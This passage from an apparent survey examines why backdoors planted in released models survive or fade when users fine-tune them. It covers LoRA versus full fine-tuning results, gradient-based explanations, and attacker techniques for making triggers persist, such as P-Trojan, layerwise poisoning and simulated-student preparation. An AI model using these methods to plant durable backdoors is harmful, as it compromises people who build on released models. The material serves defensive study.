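Here *A* and *B* are two narrow grids that the user trains, and *s* is a scaling factor. Suppose *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes a million weights. If *A* has 8 rows and *B* has 8 columns, the user trains only 16,000 numbers.

For an input *x*, the layer now produces *Wx* + *sBAx*. The teacher would have produced only *Wx*, so the layer's output changes even though the original weights don't. Yao and colleagues' lemma requires unchanged outputs up to layer $K_t$, so it still applies if the user adds LoRA only above that layer. If the user adds LoRA at or below it, the lemma no longer applies, and only a test can show whether the trigger survives.

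Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) ran such tests on three language models in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, but their triggers were tied to a label rather than to a representation at a chosen layer. The attacker poisoned each model with one collection of film reviews, and the user fine-tuned it on clean sentences from another. The trigger was a rare word, a fixed sentence or a particular sentence structure. The researchers also tested prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few numbers that go into the model along with the text. The table gives the ASR after the user's training.

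| Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| BERT | Fixed sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| BERT | Sentence structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 91.3% |
| RoBERTa | Rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | Fixed sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% |
| RoBERTa | Sentence structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 80.6% |
| LLaMA | Rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 100% |
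| LLaMA | Fixed sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA | Sentence structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 95.1% |

LoRA left a higher ASR than full fine-tuning in all nine cases, by between 11 and 86 points. For the word and sentence triggers, the ASR was nearly as high as with prompt tuning. For the sentence-structure triggers, it fell between the other two methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the user's clean data weakens these triggers more because sentence structures also occur in ordinary text. Overall, the results for LoRA in these tests were much closer to those for freezing the model than to those for retraining it.

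Accuracy also gave the LLaMA user no reason to prefer full fine-tuning. With the rare-word trigger in the teacher, the LoRA student was right on 95.9% of clean sentences and the fully fine-tuned student on 92.2%.

However, full fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor. When the attacker had the user's own training data, between 27.5% and 99.7% of attacks still worked after full fine-tuning, and at least 97.9% after LoRA. Most notably, success after full fine-tuning rose from 14.2% to 99.7% for LLaMA with the fixed sentence.

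*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on the rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers. Its figures for film-review sentences match Zhao and colleagues' to the decimal, so the two papers count as one measurement of that task. On product reviews, the ASR was between 20.3% and 99.6% after full fine-tuning and between 84.2% and 100% after LoRA. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the ASR was at least 98% after either method.

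The grammar result probably overstates the backdoor's effect. Inserting a word or sentence in the middle of a text can make it ungrammatical, and "ungrammatical" is the target answer under the dataset's usual labelling. Some of the apparent successes may therefore be correct answers. The published tables don't show how often a clean model labels the same inputs ungrammatical, so we can't tell how many.

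### Why LoRA leaves the trigger in place

A common explanation for these results is that LoRA's addition is too simple because it has "low rank", meaning only a few independent directions. Luong and Chen argue that its size and direction matter more. Suppose that, for a positive review containing the trigger, the poisoned weights put the label "negative" 6 points ahead. If the LoRA addition raises "positive" by 0.5 points, the student still answers "negative", which leads by 5.5 points. The user would have to scale the addition up more than twelvefold to reverse the answer.

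They measured how strongly each weight matrix can amplify an input. In models based on BERT and RoBERTa, the LoRA addition amplified inputs far less than the original weights did. When they scaled up the addition after training a LLaMA student, the ASR stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as expected from the example. Very large increases also reduced accuracy on clean text. Low rank alone does not prevent forgetting, since their modified form of LoRA is still low-rank but cut the rare-word trigger's success rate in BERT from 99.7% to 7.5% on film-review sentences.

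Luong and Chen also suggest that the models had little left to learn during LoRA training. The attacker had poisoned them on a similar task, so BERT and RoBERTa classified 75.8% and 81.3% of the film-review sentences correctly before the user's training began. This can't fully explain why the backdoor survived, because LLaMA started at 51.1%, barely better than guessing between two labels, and LoRA raised it to about 96% while leaving both triggers at 100%.

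How much of the trigger survives can depend on which variant of LoRA the user chooses. On film-review sentences, the rare-word trigger in BERT had a success rate of 35% to 56% with three variants, compared with 99.7% with standard LoRA. The fixed-sentence trigger succeeded at least 99.9% of the time with all three variants. An attacker who knows only that a user will choose LoRA therefore doesn't know how much of the trigger will remain.

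There is less evidence for image models. Jin and colleagues tested LoRA once, on their own attack, which they designed to survive retraining of every layer. The attack success rate fell to 55.0%, although LoRA trained only 2.5% of the weights. We can't tell from a single run how much of the drop in attack success rate was due to LoRA.

Freezing weights is one way to preserve what a teacher has learned. Other methods let the weights change but are designed to keep the model from forgetting earlier tasks. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* finds that these methods can also make backdoors last longer, as long as the student still performs well on the task the attacker targeted.

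The comparison can reverse if the poison is in the user's own training data. In *SCOUT* (2025), which studies that kind of attack, full fine-tuning produced a higher ASR than LoRA. Here the user's training creates the backdoor, and a method that changes the model more can create a stronger one. Choosing LoRA may therefore reduce the user's risk from poisoned data but increase the risk from a poisoned teacher.

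## Why does clean fine-tuning erase some triggers and leave others?

Fine-tuning every weight does not reliably remove a trigger. In the previous section's language-model tests, it left some triggers working less than 10% of the time and others working almost always. Both outcomes can also occur in a classifier with only a few parameters.

Suppose the company's system gives each photograph one score, and a score above zero means "finance director":

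$$z=c+w\,t$$

Here *t* is a feature that equals 1 when the attacker's patch is in the picture and 0 otherwise, *w* is the weight on that feature, and *c* is the contribution of everything else in the picture. In the poisoned teacher, *w* is 5. A photograph of another employee has *c* = −2, so it scores −2 without the patch and 3 with it, and the patch makes the model identify the employee as the director.

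The company now trains on clean photographs. Each step moves a weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For *w* the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,t$$

No clean photograph contains the patch, so *t* is always 0, which makes the gradient 0 too. Fine-tuning therefore leaves *w* at 5, however many steps it runs.

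Many training procedures add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 0.1%, then after 1,000 steps

$$w=5\times 0.999^{1000}\approx 1.84$$

The photograph with the patch now scores −2 + 1.84 = −0.16, so the backdoor fails. It first failed at step 916, when *w* dropped below 2. Decay also shrinks the weights behind *c*, but training on the clean photographs keeps restoring them, so the example treats *c* as fixed at −2.

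Real weight decay can be much slower than this. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) studied image classifiers that their owners keep updating. The paper's default settings would shrink an unused weight by roughly 0.005% a step, so *w* would need about 18,000 steps to fall below 2.

The trigger can also fail while *w* stays at 5. If training makes the system more confident that this employee is not the director, *c* might fall from −2 to −6, and the photograph with the patch would score −1.

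### A feature that clean pictures share

Now let the patch be red, and let *t* measure how much red there is in the corner of the picture. The patch gives *t* = 1. A few clean photographs have a reddish wall behind the person, which gives *t* = 0.2. With the usual loss for a two-way classifier, the gradient for one photograph is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=(p-y)\,t$$

where *p* is the probability that the system assigns to "director", and *y* is 1 for the director and 0 for anyone else.

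For an ordinary employee in front of the red wall, the score is −2 + 5 × 0.2 = −1, which gives a probability of about 27%. The answer is right, but the probability should be closer to 0. The gradient is 0.27 × 0.2 ≈ 0.054, so with a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers *w* by 0.0054. If *c* stays at −2, about 700 such steps bring *w* below 2 and disable the trigger, even though the company has never seen the patch.

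If the person in front of the red wall is the director, the gradient has the opposite sign. With *c* = 0 the score is 1 and the probability is 73%, so one step of clean training raises *w* by the same 0.0054, which strengthens the backdoor. A shared feature can therefore help or harm the attacker, depending on which labels go with it in the user's data.

### Silent neurons

A deep network has no input marked "patch", but Gu and colleagues' road-sign network had a group of neurons that played a similar role, responding only to the trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) also found such neurons in a poisoned face recogniser and a poisoned speech recogniser, and used them to explain why clean fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor. In these networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, and gradient descent changes only the weights of neurons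 that at least one training input activates. A neuron that no clean input activates therefore keeps its weights during clean fine-tuning, as *w* did in the first example. *BAN* (2024) gives the same explanation.

Liu and colleagues also built a version of each attack in which the trigger works through the same neurons as clean inputs. If their explanation is right, fine-tuning should weaken this version more. The table gives each attack's success rate before and after the user fine-tuned the model on clean data for the same task.

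| Task | Mostly separate neurons: before | After | Shared neurons: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 78.0% | 52.0% |
| Road signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 89.9% | 41.9% |

The road-sign results fit the explanation, although any wrong answer counts as success there, not only one the attacker chose. The face and speech results don't fit it. Fine-tuning completely removed the face trigger, a pair of sunglasses, even though the neurons behind it were easy to tell apart from the rest. In the speech task, the version with shared neurons survived slightly better.

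Part of the mismatch may arise because "silent" neurons are not always completely silent. Liu and colleagues identified them by their low average activity on clean inputs, so they could still respond weakly to some of those inputs. A backdoor can also fail because other weights have changed, as when *c* fell to −6. Liu and colleagues also point out that a trigger can work without activating silent neurons, either by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate or by activating shared neurons unusually strongly. Silence on clean data explains how a trigger can survive, but it is not enough to predict that the trigger will.

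### Catastrophic forgetting

The change to the shared feature is a small case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new task abruptly gets worse at an earlier one. Researchers in continual learning, where one model learns a series of tasks, usually try to prevent this. But it would help a user with a poisoned teacher, because the earlier task is the backdoor.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, take over a standard measure of it. For a set *X* of inputs from the earlier task, forgetting is the total squared change in the model's outputs:

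$$\Delta=\sum_{x\in X}\big(f_{\text{after}}(x)-f_{\text{before}}(x)\big)^2$$

In the weight-decay example, the score of the photograph with the patch fell from 3 to −0.16, so Δ is about 10. Δ is the same whether the score rises or falls by a given amount, so a trigger whose score rose from 3 to 6.16 would have the same Δ, even though the rise would help the attacker.

If a model is approximately linear in its weights, fine-tuning changes each output by the inner product of that output's gradient and the change in the weights. (An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.) If the gradient and the weight change are orthogonal, meaning their inner product is zero, the user's training does not change that output. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that the gradients of clean and backdoor tasks tend to be nearly orthogonal, so learning one task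 barely affects the other.

Zhu and colleagues also cite the finding that forgetting is worse when two tasks are more similar, which happens because similar tasks rely on the same weights. The clean photographs with a red wall could damage the trigger only because they resembled it. Zhu and colleagues add that some attacks are far from orthogonal to the clean task, so the user's training changes more of the weights those attacks rely on.

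### One training step

Zhan and colleagues derive a rule for how a single step of clean training changes a backdoor. Let $L_{bd}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the target output a high probability on triggered inputs, and let $G_{bd}$ be its gradient. Let $G_{cl}$ be the gradient of the user's loss on clean data. The user takes an ordinary step against the clean gradient, with learning rate η:

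$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,G_{cl}$$

For a small enough step, the change in any loss is approximately its gradient times the change in the weights. Applied to the backdoor loss, this gives

$$L_{bd}(\theta')\approx L_{bd}(\theta)+G_{bd}\cdot(\theta'-\theta)=L_{bd}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{bd}\cdot G_{cl}$$

Suppose the backdoor loss is 0.10 and the learning rate is 0.01. For a single triggered input, the loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, so we can calculate that probability from the loss.

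| Inner product of the two gradients | Backdoor loss after one step | Probability of the target output |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.105 | 90.0% |
| 0 | 0.100 | 90.5% |
| +0.2 | 0.098 | 90.7% |

If the inner product is negative, weight changes that improve the model on clean data weaken the backdoor, as with the ordinary employee in front of the red wall. If it is positive, those changes strengthen the backdoor, as with the director in the same place. If it is zero, the clean step has no first-order effect on the backdoor.

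One step changes little, but fine-tuning takes thousands. The formula describes the next step well but a whole training run only loosely, because both gradients change as the weights move, and their inner product changes with them. If the inner product stayed at −0.5, the loss would reach 5.1 after 1,000 steps and the target's probability would fall to 0.6%. If it stayed at +0.2, the formula would give a loss of zero after 50 steps and a negative loss after that, which is impossible.

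### Strength and compatibility

The rule contains two properties of the released model that might affect survival, and Zhan and colleagues measured both. They call the first one strength:

$$S=-\log(L_{bd}+\epsilon)$$

where ϵ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The lower the backdoor loss at release, the greater the strength. The other property, gradient compatibility, is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the direction of the backdoor gradient:

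$$C=\frac{G_{bd}\cdot G_{cl}}{\lVert G_{bd}\rVert}$$

Two backdoors can have the same attack success rate but different strengths. In the toy classifier, backdoors with *w* = 5 and *w* = 10 both have a success rate of 100% on the example photograph at release. Under the same weight decay, the first fails at step 916 and the second at step 1,609.

Zhan and colleagues varied the two properties by mixing different amounts of two small LoRA additions into one poisoned coding model. One addition lowered the backdoor loss, and the other changed the compatibility. They then put every variant through the same supervised fine-tuning at least twice. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, the ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

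These experiments support both factors, but the paper leaves unresolved how much each one contributes independently. The two additions act on the same weights, so the experiments could not change one property while holding the other exactly constant. The sweeps also used an earlier split of the data, in which a few hundred of the clean task runs used for the additions also appeared in the user's training data. With that split, even the unmodified backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model kept a 40% success rate after SFT, compared with 20% under the stricter split used for the main results. The ordering of the variants is therefore better evidence than the exact percentages.

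Their unmodified backdoors show how hard the two factors are to separate. In three models of different sizes, compatibility at release was −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135. For all three, the rule predicts that clean training will initially weaken the trigger, and it did. The model with the value closest to zero kept the most of its backdoor, but it also had the strongest backdoor.

Compatibility can take negative values like these even when the two gradients are nearly orthogonal. It depends on the size of the clean gradient, so a small component along the backdoor direction may belong to a much larger clean gradient that points almost entirely elsewhere. Even a small component can matter over thousands of steps. An attacker would like to make that component positive before release. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) claim to prove in *BadCLIP++* that, for their attack, the two gradients point the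 same way near the released weights.

### A loss with a single minimum

Li and colleagues prove that clean fine-tuning must eventually remove a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex loss curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount, so it has exactly one minimum.

A model with one weight θ shows the idea. Let the clean loss be ½θ², with its minimum at 0, and the backdoor loss ½(θ − 10)², with its minimum at 10. An attacker who poisons a share α of the training data makes the model minimise

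$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=\alpha\,L_{bd}(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{cl}(\theta)$$

The minimum is at θ = 1 when α = 0.1 and at θ = 2 when α = 0.2. Starting from θ = 1, the user then trains on clean data only. The clean loss falls from there to its minimum at θ = 0, with no other minimum in between where training could stop. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so θ is about 0.005 after 50 steps.

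The theorem extends this to many weights and to training on random samples of the data. With a suitable learning rate, the user's model gets within an expected distance ε of the model that clean training alone would have produced, after a number of steps equal to

$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\varepsilon\,\big(\alpha\,\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_b\big)}$$

Here σ_b is the minimum curvature of the clean loss, σ_p is the minimum curvature of the backdoor loss, and γ_p limits how quickly the slope of the backdoor loss can change. Fine-tuning takes more steps when the poisoning is heavier or when the result must be closer to the clean model, but no backdoor survives unlimited training.

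Deep networks do not meet the strong convexity condition, and neither does the first toy classifier. Its clean loss is the same whether *w* is 5 or 0, so the loss is flat in that direction and gives training no gradient to move the weight back. Strong convexity rules out such silent features by assumption. Weight decay restores the missing curvature by adding a quadratic penalty on every weight, and with weight decay the trigger did fade. The theorem and the silent-neuron explanation are therefore compatible, because the theorem applies when the clean loss has a slope in the direction that affects the trigger, and the silent-neuron explanation applies when it is flat there.

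The theorem makes two further assumptions that need not hold for a published teacher. It assumes that the user's clean data comes from the same distribution as the original training data, but a company that builds a staff recogniser from a celebrity recogniser has moved to a new task. It also assumes that the attacker has only poisoned the training data and has not adjusted the weights directly.

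Li and colleagues' tests on deep networks depart from the theory in one respect. Raising the share of poisoned data at first made backdoors last longer, as the formula predicts. Beyond a certain share, raising it further shortened their survival, until they did not survive a single update. Li and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

### A region where both losses are low

If many settings of a deep network's weights work well, the user's training may find one near the teacher's weights that still contains the backdoor. Liu and colleagues described this possibility in 2018. They said that for a backdoor to survive, the attacker must supply weights close to a minimum of the clean loss where the trigger still works.

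Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, looked for such a region. They fine-tuned image classifiers poisoned with four different attacks, using all the clean data they had so that a shortage could not explain a failure. Then they drew a straight line through the weights before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{\text{before}}+t\,(\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}})$$

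Along the line from the poisoned model (*t* = 0) to the fine-tuned one (*t* = 1), the clean loss fell steadily. But for every attack except BadNets, the backdoor loss stayed low, so the trigger kept working. When Wei and colleagues continued along the same line beyond *t* = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially while the clean loss hardly changed, which means fine-tuning had moved the model in a useful direction but not far enough.

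Their explanation starts where the first-order rule has nothing to offer. If the attacker has trained the backdoor until its loss is at a minimum, then $G_{bd}$ is zero, and so is its inner product with any clean gradient. What remains is the curvature of the backdoor loss, a matrix *H*:

$$L_{bd}(\theta_t)-L_{bd}(\theta_{\text{before}})\approx\frac{t^2}{2}\,d^{\top}Hd,\qquad d=\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}}$$

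The increase grows with the square of the distance, so if fine-tuning raises the backdoor loss by 0.05, going twice as far in the same direction raises it by 0.20. This may also help explain why stronger triggers survived better in Zhan and colleagues' sweeps. As a loss of this kind approaches zero, its gradient usually does too, so the first clean steps have little effect on a very strong backdoor, even when they move in a direction that raises its loss.

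How well fine-tuning removes a trigger varies widely with the attack. Wei and colleagues compared seven attacks using the same network design and the same share of poisoned data. The user had clean images equal to 5% of the original training set.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small fixed patch | 95.0% | 1.5% |
| Input-aware | Pattern that differs from picture to picture | 98.3% | 1.7% |
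| SIG | Faint periodic signal | 98.3% | 2.4% |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the picture | 89.7% | 17.1% |
| SSBA | Hidden pattern made for each picture | 97.9% | 74.8% |
| LF | Low-frequency pattern | 99.3% | 78.4% |
| Blended | Image mixed faintly into the picture | 99.9% | 96.1% |

These figures seem to conflict with the experiment along the line, in which the backdoor loss for WaNet and Input-aware reportedly stayed low. Here, fine-tuning removed most or nearly all of both attacks' success. The two experiments used different amounts of clean data and may have differed in other training details. Whether a model stays in the low-loss region thus seems to depend on the particular training run as well as on the attack.

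A flatter backdoor loss should allow a trigger to survive larger weight changes during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested this by training poisoned models towards flat minima, with three degrees of flatness. Flatness clearly protected BadNets, whose success rate after fine-tuning rose from 1.5% to 26%, 33% and 71%. It did little or nothing for the other two triggers. WaNet stayed between 16% and 21%, close to its original 17%, and Blended was between 72% and 83%, below the 96% of the ordinary attack.

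*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that a poisoned model's loss on clean data is less smooth than a clean model's. This is compatible with the region that Wei and colleagues describe, which concerns the backdoor loss along the path the user's training takes. That loss can be flat even when the loss on clean data is rough.

### Learning rate, length, data and distance

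A higher learning rate increases the effect of each step in the first-order rule, and it can carry the model out of a low-loss region that smaller steps would not leave. Li and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits and everyday objects. After the poisoning, the owner updated each classifier 14 or 15 times on clean pictures in which the digits gradually rotated or the objects gradually shifted in colour. They counted a backdoor as surviving while its success rate stayed above 50%. When they raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, no backdoor survived even the first update.

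The high rate also reduced accuracy on clean pictures. After 15 updates, it had fallen from 99% to 91% for digits and from 92% to 60% for objects. Li and colleagues then let the rate climb to 0.5 and return to zero within each update. In most cases the backdoor still disappeared at once, and accuracy stayed at 99% for digits and 91% for objects. Apparently the rate has to be high for only part of each update, and the low rate at the end lets the model recover its accuracy. Their default was a constant 0.01, which had given the best accuracy of the constant rates they tried, so an owner who wasn't thinking about backdoors would have had a reason to choose a rate that is less effective at removing them.

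Longer training helps less than the convex theorem would suggest. When Li and colleagues quadrupled the number of passes over the data in each update, backdoors usually survived for fewer updates, but the improvement was small and unreliable. Zhan and colleagues continued the SFT of their 7-billion-weight coding model for another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 examples, which lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%. It stayed at about 16% over a further 800 steps. This may be because the clean gradient is close to zero once a model fits its training data well, so by the first-order rule, further steps barely change the backdoor loss.

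New examples can make the clean gradient large again. Zhan and colleagues took a model from near the end of that run, when its ASR was 17%, and trained it on 4,871 examples it had not seen. After 3,100 updates the ASR was 2%. They caution that this does not isolate the effect of novelty. The new examples were task runs in which the agent had failed, whereas the old ones were successes, and the run on new data was much longer than the parallel run of 800 updates. They also did not show that the model remained as useful. Still, the result agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that large amounts of clean text weakened their triggers much more than extra passes over the same text.

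The effect of distance between tasks depends on which tasks one compares. Li and colleagues varied the distance between the old clean data and the new, and models forgot their backdoors sooner when the pictures changed more from one update to the next. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that similar tasks cause more forgetting, but they are concerned with the distance between the clean task and the backdoor, so the two results need not conflict. A user who moves from celebrities to irises will have to change many weights, because the new task is far from the teacher's original one. The backdoor can still survive if none of those changes affects the response to the patch. A user who stays with faces may destroy it with much smaller changes if the photographs often have something red in the corner. An attacker can measure a backdoor's strength before publishing the teacher, but both distances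 depend on data that only the user has.

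## Can an attacker prepare a model for fine-tuning it will never see?

An attacker who can't see the user's training can still make an assumption about it and design the teacher to fit. In Kurita and colleagues' formulation, the attacker needs *L*(FT(θ)) to be small without knowing FT, the user's fine-tuning. The attacks below replace FT with a single training step on similar data, a set of simulated students, or an assumption that early layers will hardly change or that the user will keep the architecture. The attacker regains control only when what the user does fits the assumption.

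### Clean training will help the backdoor

By the first-order rule, a step of clean training weakens a backdoor when the clean and backdoor gradients conflict. Kurita and colleagues therefore add a penalty for conflict to the attacker's own training loss:

$$L_{bd}(\theta)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\,-G_{bd}\cdot G_{cl}\big)$$

$G_{bd}$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss, $G_{cl}$ is the gradient of the clean loss, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, an inner product of −0.5 between the two gradients adds 0.05 to the loss, and an inner product of −0.1 adds 0.01. A positive inner product adds nothing, so the penalty has no effect once the gradients no longer conflict.

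The attacker has to compute $G_{cl}$ on substitute data, and at weights that the user's training will soon change. Later results in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* suggest that this is a serious weakness. The paper tested the penalty alone, without another part of Kurita and colleagues' attack that replaces the representations of individual words. When the user fine-tuned at the attacker's own learning rate, the backdoor survived with or without the penalty. At five times that rate, on short film reviews, the success rate was 18.0% with the penalty and 12.0% without it. An unpoisoned model gave the target answer 8.9% of the time, so the penalty preserved very little of the backdoor.

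*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* describes an attack called P-Trojan. The attacker searches for trigger words that make the backdoor gradient point in nearly the same direction as the clean gradient, then poisons the model by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The attacker measures how well the gradients align by cosine similarity, their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. These gradients describe how the loss changes with the final layer's representations, because comparing gradients over billions of weights would be slow and unreliable.

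In a sentiment task, a trigger made of arbitrary rare words had a similarity of 0.20, and clean fine-tuning lowered its ASR from 100% to 70%. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%. Two triggers are too few to establish a general relation. The drop to 70% is also hard to reconcile with the first-order rule, under which clean training should have strengthened that backdoor too, since its similarity was positive. But the rule uses gradients at the released weights, and P-Trojan's attacker chooses the trigger before poisoning changes the weights, so the similarity score may predict survival without being the quantity in the rule.

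A better comparison is with a second optimised trigger, which the attacker chooses only to make the backdoor loss low. The table compares this trigger, P-Trojan and two other attacks across two rounds of fine-tuning. In the first round, the user trains on clean film reviews, the same task that the attacker poisoned. In the second, the user trains on programming and mathematics, with some clean film reviews mixed in.

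| Model | Attack | ASR at release | After film reviews | After programming and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | Trigger with low backdoor loss | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| | Direct editing of weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion weights | Rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| | Trigger with low backdoor loss | 100% | 77% | 29% |
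| | Direct editing of weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Optimising the trigger was not enough by itself, since the trigger with low backdoor loss also started at 100% and then mostly failed. This is the best evidence that agreement between the gradients matters. But the backdoor that the attacker made by editing weights directly also kept nearly all of its initial success, without trying to align gradients. That backdoor was weak from the start. Because persistence is measured relative to initial success, an attack that fails half the time can still score near 100%.

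P-Trojan also survived when the user ran the fine-tuning rounds in reverse order, ending with an ASR of 98%. Its ASR stayed at 100% when the user moved from two sentiment labels to five, and when the attacker had poisoned a mathematics task instead of film reviews.

The film reviews in the second round matter a great deal. When the user of the larger model included them, the ASR was 100% and accuracy on film reviews was 87.8%. Without them, the ASR fell to 67% and accuracy to 80.8%. The attacker in this paper doesn't know the user's later tasks, but still benefits if the user wants to keep the poisoned task working. A company that turns a general model into a programming tool and has no interest in film reviews helps the attacker less.

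### What P-Trojan's bound assumes

The same paper derives an upper limit on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning:

$$L_{bd}(\theta')\le L_{bd}(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2-\upsilon\,\Delta\,G\cos\phi$$

Here Δ is how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and cos φ is the similarity of the two gradients. β limits how sharply the loss can curve, *G* limits the size of the gradients, and υ is a positive constant that relates gradients at the final layer to gradients over the weights.

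Greater similarity lowers the limit, as the attacker would want. But the harmful term grows with the square of the distance and the protective term only in proportion to it. The limit stays at or below the original loss only while

$$\Delta\le\frac{2\,\upsilon\,G\cos\phi}{\beta}$$

If υ*G*/β is 1, the formula guarantees that the backdoor will be no weaker up to a distance of 1.2 when the similarity is 0.60, and up to 0.4 when it is 0.20. Tripling the similarity triples this distance. Beyond it, the backdoor may weaken even if the gradients agree perfectly.

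The derivation also assumes that the clean loss on the attacker's chosen task doesn't rise, and it treats fine-tuning as a single step directly against that task's gradient. Training on mathematics or programming follows other gradients, so the formula doesn't explain the second round of the experiment. The last step of the proof also requires the gradients to be as large as *G*, but the assumptions only make them no larger than *G*. A well-trained backdoor usually has a gradient close to zero, which would leave the protective term close to zero too. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for P-Trojan than the bound is.

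Liang and colleagues also rely on agreeing gradients, and they steer the model towards a flat part of the backdoor loss. PersistBD, an attack on coding agents by Zhan and colleagues, also tries to improve the agreement between gradients before release.

### Early layers will change least

Yao and colleagues' attack needs frozen layers. *Layerwise Weight Poisoning* assumes only that fine-tuning changes the early layers of a language model less than the late ones, because the early layers hold general knowledge about text.

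Ordinary poisoning makes the final layer's answer wrong on triggered text, and most of the resulting changes end up in the late layers, where fine-tuning also makes its largest changes. The layerwise attack asks every layer for the wrong answer. Let $h_i$ be layer *i*'s representation of a clean text and $\hat h_i$ its representation of the same text with the trigger. One classifier *F*, shared by all the layers, turns each representation into a label, and the attacker minimises

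$$\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(y_t,F(\hat h_i)\big)+\ell\big(y,F(h_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards the target label $y_t$ on triggered text, and the second rewards the correct label *y* on clean text. The early layers now have to learn the backdoor too, not only the layers above them.

The table gives the success rate after the user fine-tuned every layer of the model on clean text. The user's learning rate was five times the attacker's for film reviews and two and a half times for spam.

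| User's data | Attacker's data | Unpoisoned model | Ordinary poisoning | Gradient penalty | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Same collection | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 8.9% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% |
| Long film reviews | Same collection | 8.6% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 8.6% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% |
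| Lingspam e-mails | Same collection | 0.7% | 82.1% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| Lingspam e-mails | Enron e-mails | 0.7% | 44.2% | 36.2% | 79.2% |
| Enron e-mails | Same collection | 0.4% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 48.4% |
| Enron e-mails | Lingspam e-mails | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Layerwise poisoning did best in seven of the eight rows, sometimes by a wide margin. As the researchers raised the user's learning rate, the other two attacks fell below 50% at about three and a half times the attacker's rate. The layerwise backdoor lasted until the rate was so high that the student could no longer learn its task properly.

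Measurements inside the student are consistent with the explanation. After fine-tuning, the early-layer representations of triggered text still led to the target label, and the effect faded only in the last few layers. In a model poisoned with Kurita and colleagues' penalty, the early layers hardly responded to the trigger.

The attack could still fail when the user's data differed from the attacker's. An attacker who prepared with short reviews succeeded on only 15.0% of long ones, and preparing with Lingspam was nearly useless against a user with Enron e-mails. Long reviews are harder partly because one short trigger makes up little of the text. Repeating the trigger ten times raised success on them to 55.7%. In the setting where the attack did worst, a variant that needed two trigger words together reached 32.2%. The researchers suppose that learning the connection between the words has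 a more lasting effect on the model, but they didn't test this separately.

The attack also reduced accuracy somewhat. In the first row of the table, the student classified 89.5% of clean reviews correctly, compared with 92.5% for the student of an unpoisoned teacher. The attacker gains some protection against a high learning rate, but not much against unfamiliar data.

### A simulated user will resemble the real one

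An attacker who has a plausible idea of the user's task can simulate the fine-tuning in advance. The attacker fine-tunes copies of a model on similar data, checks whether the trigger works in these simulated students, and adjusts the attack until it does.

Jin and colleagues describe two earlier attacks that also prepare a backdoor to become active during fine-tuning. Hibernated Backdoor (Ning et al., 2022) aligns the clean and malicious gradients that fine-tuning would produce. The finetuning-activated backdoor, or FAB (Gloaguen et al., 2025), was designed for language models and uses meta-learning, in which the attacker adjusts the released weights according to how the model behaves after further fine-tuning. According to Jin and colleagues, both attacks assume that the user's task is close to the one the teacher originally learned.

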